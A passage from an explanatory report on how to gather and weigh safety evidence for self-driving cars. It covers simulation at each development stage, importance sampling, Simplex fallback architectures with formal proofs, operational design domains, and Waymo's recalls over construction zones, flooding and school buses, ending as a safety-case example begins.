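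The case has three phases: setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. These contain 15 stages, such as planning the tests or handling incidents. For each stage, engineers argue that the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment are suitable, and that somebody has checked each one. The argument therefore has ten parts per stage and at least 150 in all.

In test planning, for example, the claim that the staff are suitable rests on the test manager's CV and a separate report that checks the manager's qualifications and experience. Training data count as a material. A scoring method assesses the data against the conditions the car is meant to drive in, and could reveal too few images of wet roads at dusk.

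These parts can be separated, unlike those of a neural network. Replacing the test manager doesn't alter the data, and if engineers change the data set, they can see which claims need review. The division also lets them find causes of failure that they would miss by analysing only perception and planning, such as an untrained tester or an outdated list of requirements.

Suitable staff and good data make a safe car more likely, but they don't show how often it will miss a crate. The case moves from "the vehicle is acceptably safe" to "the vehicle meets all its requirements", supported by the claim that those requirements are complete and correct. That supporting claim is one of the hardest to justify for an end-to-end car on an open road. Any estimate of the failure rate still has to come from driving the complete system, on the road or in a simulator.

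## Evidence from simulation at each stage of development

A simulator lets developers test how the complete system responds to a crate in its path without hurting anybody, even before the car exists. A simulator's validity depends on the purpose of the test, so one that is good enough at one stage of development can be useless at the next.

| Stage | What engineers want to know | What must be realistic | What may be crude |
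|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models during design | What must each element achieve for the car to stop in time? | Speeds, delays and braking rates | Scenery, sensors, the shape of the car |
| Real software in a simulated world | Does the software make safe decisions? | Everything the software receives, its timing, and how other road users react | Anything the software never receives |
| Real hardware in the loop | Does the software still work on its own computer, sensors and cables? | Timing and electrical signals | Scenery, unless the test includes the sensors |
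| Replay of recorded drives | Does the new perception software detect what was there? | The record of what was there | Reactions of other road users |
| Regression tests after an update | Has anything got worse? | Conditions that stay the same from run to run | The exact failure rate |

### Before there is a car

During design, the simulator can be little more than the stopping-distance formula. Engineers might draw a speed, a road friction and a detection distance at random for each of 10,000 crates, then count how often the car stops in time. They can model the car as a point on a line, but the friction values have to match real roads because they largely determine the result.

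Sifakis and Harel think coarse simulation is enough to check mission-level properties, such as whether the car reaches its destination, but that questions about how the vehicle moves need fine detail. They also want the simulator to supply facts that a program can check, such as "the crate is 40 metres ahead in this lane", with consistent distances and travel times. Simulators built on game engines often look realistic but don't supply such facts. Even a low-fidelity simulator can reveal real bugs, as one did in a robot's navigation system in work cited by Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*.

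### The real software in a simulated world

Once the software exists, it can drive a simulated car. Engineers who only want to test planning can skip the camera images and give the planning software a correct list of objects. To test perception as well, they need simulated sensor data realistic enough that the perception network responds as it would on the road.

Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, describe a platform of this second kind at the car supplier Denso, for a self-parking car. In their main scenario, two pedestrians walk out from the parking spaces, and the nearer one may hide the other. The simulator generates camera images, a learned detector turns them into a list of objects, and an emergency braking system reacts to the list. The simulator also holds the true position of every pedestrian,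 so engineers can check each detection against it.

The detector usually missed animals, which were absent from its training images. A run-time monitor raised the estimated risk when this happened, so the engineers know what to add to the training images before they retrain the detector. But Esen and Liao trained and tested the detector on images from the same simulator, so its successes in simulation are weak evidence that it would work with a real camera in a car park.

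A simulator can also run slower than real time. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart in a virtual world, the lidar simulation was so slow that they used only the 30 degrees straight ahead. Even then, the simulator needed about a minute to simulate 57 seconds of driving, and the delay grew as the test went on.

### Real hardware

In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the vehicle's own computer, and sometimes its sensors and brakes, to a simulated or staged world. Bloomfield and colleagues put the golf cart on rollers in a test room and placed a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart. The perception network often classified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. It also classified some of the equipment in the room as a fridge.

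Three problems appeared in the room but not in the virtual world. The cart rarely detected the car ahead, its lidar sometimes missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot, and after a single brake command the cart could not speed up again until it had stopped completely. The first problem was partly an artefact of the printed panel. The last was a weakness in the specification, because one false detection was enough to stop the cart.

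In *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS*, Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser (2024) propose four levels of testing for small drones: individual components, simulation, hardware in the loop, and field flights. They advise running them in that order because failures at lower levels are less dangerous. Popular drone simulators omit fluctuating satellite signals and radio interference. They model constant wind or statistical turbulence, but not how buildings and terrain deflect the wind, so a drone could complete thousands of simulated flights and still crash in a gust at the corner of a tower block.

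### Recorded drives and repeated tests

Recorded drives provide real sensor data, so developers can run retrained perception software on old recordings and count the objects it misses, if someone has labelled what was there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept such open-loop tests for validating sensing but not planning, because real road users react to what the car does and a recording cannot show those reactions.

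Regression tests check whether an update has made anything worse. For these tests, repeatability can matter more than realism, since a moderate error in, for example, simulated friction affects both the old and new versions. Bloomfield and colleagues found that the timing of their virtual tests varied from run to run, so a difference in results was not necessarily caused by the software update.

Suppose random timing gives the car a 2% chance of failing each of 1,000 scenarios. Two runs of the same software will disagree on about 39 scenarios, and ten new failures from an update could easily go unnoticed among them. To detect them, developers can repeat each scenario many times, or fix the random choices so that both versions meet identical traffic. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers may adjust a car to pass a fixed set of scenarios without making it much safer in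 others, so it helps to hold some scenarios back.

### Why scenarios multiply

Scenario-based testing starts from a description in words, such as "a crate falls from a lorry ahead", which Hodge and colleagues call a functional scenario. Engineers turn it into a logical scenario by choosing parameters and giving each a range or distribution, then into concrete scenarios by picking a value for every parameter.

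Even a short list of parameters produces a lot of concrete scenarios:

| Parameter | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 10 |
| Distance at which the crate lands | 10 |
| Size of the crate | 5 |
| Road friction | 4 |
| Light | 4 |
| Gap to the lorry behind | 10 |

Multiplying these gives 80,000 scenarios. At 20 seconds each, one computer needs 18 or 19 days to run them. Adding one car in the next lane, with ten starting positions and ten speeds, raises the total to 8 million scenarios and the time to about five years.

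In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) let each of the eight vehicles nearest the one being tested choose among 33 actions (31 accelerations and two lane changes) every tenth of a second. That gives 33⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, possible combinations for each tenth of a second. For a full second, the number of combinations has 122 digits.

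Developers have to choose which scenarios to simulate. Esen and Liao use a search program that scores each simulated test, for example by how close the car came to a pedestrian, and then varies the parameters to find worse cases. Hodge and colleagues use one language model to write scenarios and a second to criticise them. Their system, which runs entirely on a laptop, simulates the revised scenarios and then either writes more like the ones that caused problems or tries something new.

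Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose something closer to a driving test, which outside assessors could run without access to the car's software. To test how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic. They graded possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with what human drivers do, and selected more difficult cases than easy ones.

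*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tests Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 skills. The system passed 6. It avoided every car that cut in, but hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where one crossed away from a crosswalk.

The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so the 79% is not a crash rate. The failures that a search program finds do not give a crash rate either. Developers can use both to see what to fix, but to estimate how often the car will crash, they also need to know how often each case occurs.

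### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and then corrects the results for the increased frequency. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter in 100,000, and the car crashes in a tenth of those cases. The crash rate is then one per million encounters, so without importance sampling it would take 100 million simulated encounters to see about 100 crashes.

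Now let the simulated drivers cut in dangerously half the time. In 2,000 encounters there will be about 1,000 dangerous cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash counts only as much as its cause is common in real traffic compared with the simulator, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimate is

100 × 0.00002 / 2,000 = 0.000001,

which is the right answer from 50,000 times fewer encounters. In general, if a course of events *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) in the simulator, each crash gets the weight *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of tests. The method is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero wherever a crash is possible.

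The speed-up depends on knowing roughly where the crashes will come from, because an estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in a single test. Suppose this car also crashes in one out of 100,000 ordinary encounters, for an unsuspected reason. Its true crash rate is then 11 per million. But the test contains only about 1,000 ordinary encounters, so there is a 99% chance that none of them ends in this kind of crash and the estimate is 11 times too low. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single unexpected crash counts 100,000 times as much as the others and makes the estimate far too high.

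### Accelerated traffic

Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to continuous traffic. They trained a neural network to decide when the most critical nearby vehicle should make an aggressive move, and with what probability. The other vehicles behaved as in recorded traffic. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, stopped improving because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data, which in one experiment left less than 1% of the data.

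In tests on 400 metres of simulated two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs with ordinary traffic and about 91,000 with the trained traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The researchers also tested a real car running Autoware among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. There, 156 and 117 runs were enough, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic.

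These factors compare one kind of simulated traffic with another, so they measure how quickly the method finds the simulator's crash rate, not how accurate that rate is. Feng and colleagues varied the vehicles and the road layout but not the weather.

Several of the same researchers have since built the method into an open-source traffic simulator, described in *TeraSim* (Liu, 2025). Liu and colleagues used it to run Autoware.Universe for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, which took 936 hours on several cloud computers. They estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is research software, so this estimate can't be applied to commercial cars.

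The laps also exposed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. If another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a certain position, the car planned a new path around it and then froze. Autoware's developers have since fixed this bug. At a junction, the car stopped in the middle of its left turn for a vehicle facing a red light, because it didn't take traffic lights into account when predicting how other traffic would move.

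Liu and colleagues also compared their simulator with reality. Its simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in five years of Michigan data, and the mix of crash types was similar. But they gave Autoware the true position of every object, so its crash rate doesn't include crashes caused by perception failures.

### Validated for one driver, used for another

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself. Suppose a developer has shown that a simulator predicts the current software's accident rate almost perfectly. The developer then installs new software that, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not include the drivers' reaction, because the old software never provoked it. Its accuracy with the old software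 therefore doesn't show that it will be accurate with the new software.

This applies to the Michigan comparison, which shows that simulated human drivers crash about as often as real ones when they drive among other human drivers. It doesn't show how people react to Autoware, which often drives differently from them. For instance, Autoware responded far too cautiously in most of the cut-in cases. A real driver behind it might lose patience and overtake in a way that few recorded drivers did.

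The usual reply is that no simulator has to be right about everything. In line with this, *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) reports advice to state the purpose of a simulation and identify which aspects of it must correspond to reality. How well the advice works depends on the purpose.

The 2017 objection hardly matters if developers use the simulator only to find failures, because they can check each failure on a track or in recordings. An inaccurate simulator then wastes some of their time or misses some faults, but it doesn't support a false claim.

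A simulation that tests whether a car stops for a crate on a wet road needs realistic friction, delays and detection distances. The objection that simulated road users behave oddly matters here only if the claim also covers someone who has to react to the car, such as the driver of a lorry behind it.

Whether a simulator can estimate an overall accident rate depends largely on the precision required. If the odd action occurred once in 100 million hours, at 30 miles per hour it would cause one accident in 3 billion miles. That is negligible beside three human crashes per million miles, so it would not noticeably affect a comparison of ordinary crash rates. It would, however, invalidate a claim of one death per billion hours, the target Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind. Their objection therefore rules out using a simulator to prove extreme safety, but not most of its other uses.

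After an update, developers can at least check whether the new software brakes, steers or waits in ways not covered by the data used to model the simulated drivers. This would reveal such behaviour if it is frequent, but not if it occurs once in 100 million hours.

### Do simulated failures happen on the track?

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compared simulated tests with runs of a real car that used the Apollo driving software. In eight track runs of two scenarios that had produced failures in simulation, the car broke the safety condition five times. In one of those runs, it braked for a hesitating test pedestrian, repeatedly crept forward and finally hit it. Of the runs that simulation had predicted to be safe or marginally safe, 93.3% were safe on the track.

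With only eight runs, the true share of failures that carry over could be anywhere between about 25% and 90%. The 7% of supposedly safe runs that turned out unsafe are more worrying for assurance, because testers would not normally repeat a passed test on a track and so would miss these failures.

Simulation predicted distances on the track much less accurately than test verdicts. In one test, the car's smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on the track. In another, the smallest distance varied from 3 to 14 metres between runs on the same track. With so much variation, a single real run is a poor standard for judging a simulator. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) therefore compares whole distributions of driving behaviour in the virtual and physical worlds, as well as the failures in each.

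The track tests by Liu and colleagues produced crashes like those in their simulator, which is some evidence that the simulator represents the car's steering and brakes well enough. The agreement provides no evidence about sensors or human drivers, because in both settings the other vehicles were virtual and the car received their true positions.

Perception failures found in simulation can be checked with less effort, using recorded data. A network that misses a simulated crate at dusk may have a real weakness, or the error may come from something artificial in the image. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, developed a way to write the scenario as a short program and search labelled recordings for real scenes that match it. If the network also misses crates in those scenes, the weakness is real. The method requires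 recordings of such scenes, and there may be none for the rarest dangers.

### Learned simulators

Programmers traditionally build a simulated street object by object. A learned simulator, or predictive world model, is instead trained on recordings to generate what happens next, often as camera images. Such models are attractive for testing end-to-end cars, which may not accept a list of objects as input. Liu and colleagues say they could add one such model, NVIDIA's Cosmos, to their framework. They say that world models have shown potential for reproducing human driving over long periods, but that further research is needed to close the gap with reality.

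Their errors need measuring in several ways, because a video can look convincing and still get something important wrong. A standard measure for generated images, the Fréchet distance, compares the statistics of many generated pictures with those of real ones. Generated video can score very well on this measure even if a crate occasionally vanishes from the road between two frames.

A more useful test for perception is to recreate a recorded drive in the simulator and run the same network on the recording and the copy. If the network detects a crate from 62 metres in the recording and from 70 metres in the copy, tests in the simulator will overstate its detection range by 8 metres.

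Developers can check a traffic simulator by comparing its speeds, gaps and crashes with real records. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) distinguishes realistic vehicle behaviour just before a collision from a realistic mix of crash types across the whole set. A simulator could produce believable rear-end collisions but far too many of them. According to Liu's paper on TeraSim, data-driven simulators often fail to keep behaviour realistic over long periods, so developers should measure the error after a minute of driving as well as after a second.

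The simulated world also has to respond correctly when the car does something the recorded driver didn't. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from the crate, and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. After two seconds it should be 32 metres away, but if drivers in the training data rarely braked that hard, the network may show the crate much closer or farther away. Developers can calculate the correct distance to the crate from physics, but to know how a driver behind would react, they need examples of people reacting to similar braking, which is the same problem as in 2017.

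### Complete tests for the parts that allow them

A few hundred tests can show whether the logic of some software modules is correct, but simulation never covers all scenarios for a whole car. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, propose combining these module tests with simulated tests of the whole system. They call a set of tests complete if, under stated conditions, every correct program passes all of them and every faulty program fails at least one.

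The example is the controller of an autonomous freight train. It receives the train's speed and estimated position, a confidence value for that position, the point up to which the train may travel, and a signal that reports obstacles. It then commands the train to accelerate, coast or brake.

The inputs can take infinitely many values, but the controller only distinguishes between certain conditions, such as whether an obstacle is present or the train is above its speed limit. These conditions divide the inputs into 28 classes, and the controller should always do the same thing within a class. Each test brings the controller into one of its six internal states, which takes at most two steps, then applies an input from one of the classes and one more input to check which state the controller has reached. Covering every combination this way takes about 600 tests of at most four steps each.

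Passing the tests proves that the controller's logic matches its model only if the program has no states beyond those in the model and divides the inputs by the same conditions. Engineers can check both by analysing the source code, which gives a much firmer basis for grouping tests than assuming that a red crate and a blue one are equivalent. They can't do this for a neural network, which has no written conditions to inspect, and Eder and colleagues leave networks out of their proposal.

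The module tests can't simply be joined into journeys. In one, the train is far from its destination, then suddenly close to it, then far away again. The controller has to cope with such a jump in case a position sensor fails, but a real train can't move like that. The test also ends while the train is still accelerating. Module tests take the shortest route to each state, whereas a useful whole-system test follows a physically possible journey to a sensible end.

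Eder and colleagues therefore build the system tests separately, from a branching set of journeys that includes the laws of motion. Software can generate part of this set, but experts have to supply the sensible endings and exclude sequences that occur only when something has gone wrong. Many of these tests could run at once in the cloud, while a coordinating program tracks which transitions in the controller's model have been covered and directs new tests to those not yet covered.

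A cloud computer isn't the computer on the train, so a test there doesn't automatically earn certification credit, meaning that an assessor accepts it as part of the required evidence. Eder and colleagues expect credit to depend on several conditions:

- The cloud runs the original machine code on a virtual prototype, a detailed software model of the train's hardware.
- Somebody has shown that the virtual prototype represents the hardware faithfully.
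- Engineers can trace the tests to the requirements they check.
- A reasonable share of the tests also runs on the real train. Eder and colleagues suggest enough to exercise every normal transition in the controller's model, leaving most reactions to faulty inputs to the module tests.

The standards would have to change before cloud tests could count in this way. When the proposal was published in 2021, its authors had not yet evaluated it in depth, even on their own example. It is most promising for conventional software with a modest number of states, which in a car could include a brake controller or the logic that switches to a back-up system. For perception, and for planning that depends on how people react, developers would still have to show that the simulated world is realistic enough, and the virtual prototype of a computer doesn't help with that.

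## Evidence gathered while the system operates

A car in service meets real people and real weather, so its developers no longer have to imitate them. While driving, it can also check whether the assumptions behind the earlier evidence still hold. Developers can then let an unproven controller drive, as long as a simpler one is ready to take over.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to methods for trying out new controllers and updating old ones on safety-critical systems. A high-performance controller, perhaps a trained network, normally controls the system. A monitor watches the system and can switch to a simple fallback controller.

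Suppose the braking car has a learned planner and a fallback that only brakes, at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road. The monitor checks ten times a second whether the fallback could still stop the car in time if the planner kept control until the next check. At 20 metres per second, the worst the planner could do is accelerate, say at 2 metres per second squared. By the next check, the car would have covered 2 metres and reached 20.2 metres per second. If the fallback takes half a second to act, the car travels another 10.1 metres before it starts braking and 34 metres while braking. Adding 2 metres for error in the reported distance gives 48.1 metres, so the fallback takes over when the reported distance is at or below that.

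Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, use the term "recoverable region" for the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. For the car, this is every combination of speed and distance from which it can still stop in time. Engineers have to prove that the fallback works throughout this region and that the monitor always switches to the fallback before the car leaves it. They also need evidence for the braking rate, the half-second delay and the accuracy of the reported distances.

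The developer doesn't have to prove anything about the learned planner, because the safety calculation already allows for the worst the planner can do. The developer can therefore retrain it every week without redoing the proof. Zheng and colleagues describe the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than making the controller verifiable. Even an end-to-end model could serve as the planner, although the monitor would still need to be given a list of obstacles.

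The monitor can look up a region that engineers calculated in advance, or repeatedly compute what the fallback would do from the current state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system as an example of the second approach. It also describes filters that adjust the main controller's commands gradually instead of replacing them.

### A proof for pulling over

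Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, developed a logic for proving that such switching is safe. Its statements have the form

A : [P] α [Q] : G

If P is true at the start and A stays true throughout, the program α finishes with Q true, and G is true the whole time. For the fallback in the braking car, P could be that the gap is large enough, A that the road is dry, Q that the car's speed is zero, and G that the car has not collided with anything.

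To combine two controllers, engineers choose a condition C. The first controller runs as long as C is true, and then the second takes over. Engineers must prove that the second controller's starting condition still holds when C fails. This proof would fail for a monitor that waited to switch until the crate was 40 metres away, because the second controller needs more than 43 metres.

Eberhart and colleagues applied the logic to a car that has to cross to the hard shoulder and stop at a set place, with three other vehicles nearby. The main controller is a research planner from Mazda with no guarantees. The first fallback performs a proven manoeuvre, such as accelerating and merging in front of another vehicle, but the proof assumes that the other vehicles hold a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, a second fallback keeps the safe distance required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety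 and drops the goal of reaching the shoulder.

The proof guarantees that the car avoids collisions and ends the manoeuvre at the stopping place if the other vehicles hold their speed. If they don't, it guarantees only that the car avoids collisions, provided that vehicles behind it keep a safe distance. Both guarantees rely on exact positions and speeds. Control could pass back and forth between the controllers forever, so engineers need a timer or a limit on switches to ensure that the manoeuvre ends.

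In simulation there were no collisions, and the car reached the stopping place in every setting where the other vehicles didn't brake. In one run, a vehicle braked for two seconds while the car was accelerating to merge. By the time the second fallback returned control, merging in front of the other vehicle was no longer safe, so the car merged behind it.

### Missed hazards and bad places to stop

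If the monitor and the planner use the same list of objects, neither will respond to a crate that the perception system misses, even if the proof is good.

On 19 April 2026, five Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into freeway construction zones. Waymo described the incident to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The cars had not recognised the signs, so a monitor with a proven rule against entering construction zones would not have stopped them if it relied on the same recognition.

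Developers can give the monitor its own sensor, but that sensor will raise false alarms too. Suppose the car meets a real crate every 2,000 kilometres and the extra sensor reports a nonexistent one every 200 kilometres. The fallback will then brake hard unnecessarily ten times for each real crate, often with another vehicle behind.

Even a correct alarm is of little use if stopping is dangerous. Dozens of cars stopping for the same reason can close a district, where a single stopped car would only be a nuisance. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 during which Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights. They blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so it is a weak source for the exact figures.

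A better fallback might drive out of the junction before stopping. But it would then need to perceive other traffic and predict its movements, which makes the fallback much harder to prove safe. The Simplex architecture saves the most work where a very simple action is nearly always safe.

### The cost of caution

Bloomfield and colleagues' golf cart had to stop completely after one false detection, a small example of how an overcautious safety mechanism disrupts operation. A correct proof can have a similar effect. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that verification tools overestimate where a system might go, so the region they can prove safe is smaller than the region that is actually safe. The fallback then takes over when it doesn't need to. In the pull-over design, the second fallback takes over if any of the three vehicles changes speed at all, even if that vehicle is accelerating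 out of the way.

If perception first detects the crate at 50 metres and the monitor switches to braking at 48.1 metres, the learned planner has only about a tenth of a second to start changing lanes. With a detection range of 80 metres, it would have about 1.6 seconds.

Maderbacher and colleagues reduce needless switches by extending the proof during operation. When the monitor overrules the main controller, the fallback takes over, and software tries to prove that the fallback could also have kept the system safe from the state the main controller was heading for. If the proof succeeds, the main controller keeps control the next time this happens. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, instead describe a system that recalculates the safe region for the current context and chooses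 among several fallbacks. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

### Leaving the operational design domain

The 48.1 metres apply only to a dry road, so the car also has to detect when it is leaving its operational design domain. That requires a measurable sign of each limit, such as rain on the windscreen, and a response that is safe once the car has crossed that limit.

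The response also takes time. With a detection range of 50 metres, the braking car has to stay below 16 metres per second on a wet road. If it is travelling at 20 when rain starts, slowing gently by 2 metres per second squared takes two seconds. The car travels 36 metres in that time and might not be able to stop in time for a crate. The developer can avoid this by slowing the car when rain is forecast, but it would then drive slowly on many roads that stay dry.

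A car can also detect the limit and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This moved part of the check out of the individual car. A map can keep a car away from a road that often floods, so the car doesn't have to judge the water's depth from a camera image, but it won't help on a road that has never flooded before. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and in early May Waymo was still working on the final remedy.

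### Widening the domain in stages

Developers can start with a narrow domain and add conditions as evidence accumulates. If a fleet drives only in dry weather, its developer can record how many hours it was parked because of rain, how suddenly the showers began and how often monitor readings came close to their limits. The developer then knows what to test before allowing light rain, and can start with a few cars, as Bishop and colleagues propose for new fleets. Data from dry roads can't show how the cars drive in rain, so each new condition also requires track tests or trips with a safety driver.

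Operators sometimes have to shrink the domain again. After the construction-zone incidents in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's filing, the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began updating the software on 16 June and started to reopen freeways on 25 June.

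The fleet's record can then help show whether the remedy worked, but treating clustered failures as independent can make a fix seem proven too soon. The filing lists 13 entries into construction zones in 38 days, including one on 11 April. If these were independent, about nine days without another would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. But they happened on only three dates, probably because one confusing closure can affect several cars. Counting three events instead of 13 raises the nine days to 38. These figures are rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the period.

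### What an update leaves standing

After an update, developers need to know which evidence still applies. For the braking car with a fallback, the answer might look like this:

| What changes | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| The learned planner is retrained | The proof about the fallback and the switch, perception tests, brake tests | Tests of how the whole car drives and how often the fallback takes over |
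| The perception network is retrained | Brake tests, and the proof if distances are still accurate to 2 metres | Detection range, distance errors, tests of the whole car |
| The fallback brakes less sharply | Perception tests | The switching distance, the proof, brake tests |
| The domain now includes wet roads | Results for dry roads | Braking rates, perception in rain, switching distances, the rain monitor |

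A real safety case may contain hundreds of claims, which makes such a table hard to maintain. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, cite a study which found that practitioners mostly trace the effects of changes by hand, sometimes without a record of what depends on what. Their tool links a safety case to the design models and analyses behind it, so that users can trace a change in a model or analysis to the claims it affects. They demonstrated it on an autonomous underwater vehicle.

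*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching maintenance information to each claim in an assurance case, such as the monitor that checks it and the cost of renewing its evidence. After a change, engineers would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones in order of cost and importance to safety. A monitor could also reopen a claim during operation if an assumption failed.

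Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the design stage of their framework. Their example is a robot with no learned components that patrols four points in a nuclear store. Its safety controller slows it down when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. Whenever somebody saves a changed list of properties, the software reruns a probabilistic model checker and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety argument. Engineers still have to add the maintenance information and link the results of a second model checker by hand.

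Automatic renewal can also preserve a mistake. One of the robot's properties is meant to guarantee that a warning-level reading always triggers the slower mode. Its formula requires only that the robot is in that mode at some point while the reading is at warning level. A robot that slowed after the first warning but not the second would satisfy it. The second model checker does tie each reading to the right speed, so the gap may be harmless here, but the software would repeat the inadequate check after every update.

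In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) went further in deciding what to rerun. They wrote part of the safety case for a self-parking car as a program in which each claim follows from smaller ones, and the lowest-level claims rest on evidence from testing tools. The main requirement was that the car must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

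If the requirements change, the Evidential Tool Bus always re-establishes the top-level claim and three claims about the requirements themselves. Five other claims, including those about perception, planning and control, depend on the formal version of the requirements. The software re-establishes them only if that version has changed, so correcting a spelling mistake needn't trigger new simulations.

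Sorokin and colleagues connected only one testing tool, which searches for simulated situations where the car fails. In their published code, the software records the testing claim once the tool has run and saved the failures it found. That record shows that somebody tested the current version, but a person still has to decide whether the failures are acceptable. Engineers also write the dependencies themselves, and the software can't follow any they leave out.

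### Waymo and the school buses

A dependency between two functions caused a recall in 2025. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it.

Waymo's cars already had a long-standing feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With these predictions, the older feature could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it move off to clear the way, which it had not done before. A tool that traces changes would have flagged the feature for new tests only if somebody had recorded that it depended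 on the predictions.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Most of those miles were driven before the August release. The crash record would not have revealed the problem either, because Waymo reported no related collisions. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations in about seven weeks, roughly one per 1.2 million miles.

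Waymo first said that the Atlanta car had approached from an angle where it couldn't see the bus's lights and stop sign, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* That may explain this incident, but not why such events had become more frequent. Waymo's engineers found the link to the predictions when they investigated the increase. The company installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

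Incidents continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Evidence about the updated software alone would not have covered the assistant's error.

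In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. That is strong evidence that the fix did not fully solve the problem, but it may still have helped, because the faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year and the fleet was driving more each week. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Because the fleet drives more than four million miles a week, that suggests a real improvement, although schools were closed for part of the time and a citation depends on somebody reporting the car.

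## How safety cases and regulators weigh the evidence

Before releasing a fix like Waymo's, a developer has to judge whether the tests, proofs and road records together are enough. A safety case puts that judgement in writing so that other people can check it.

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, explain how engineers build a safety case. The engineers start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one directly. They also have to justify each division, since the smaller claims might all be true and still leave out part of the original claim.

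### A safety case for the braking car

Suppose the developer claims that the car hits fewer than one in 1,000 stationary obstacles taller than 30 centimetres. The car may drive at up to 20 metres per second in dry, clear weather, and it pulls over when a monitor detects rain or fog.

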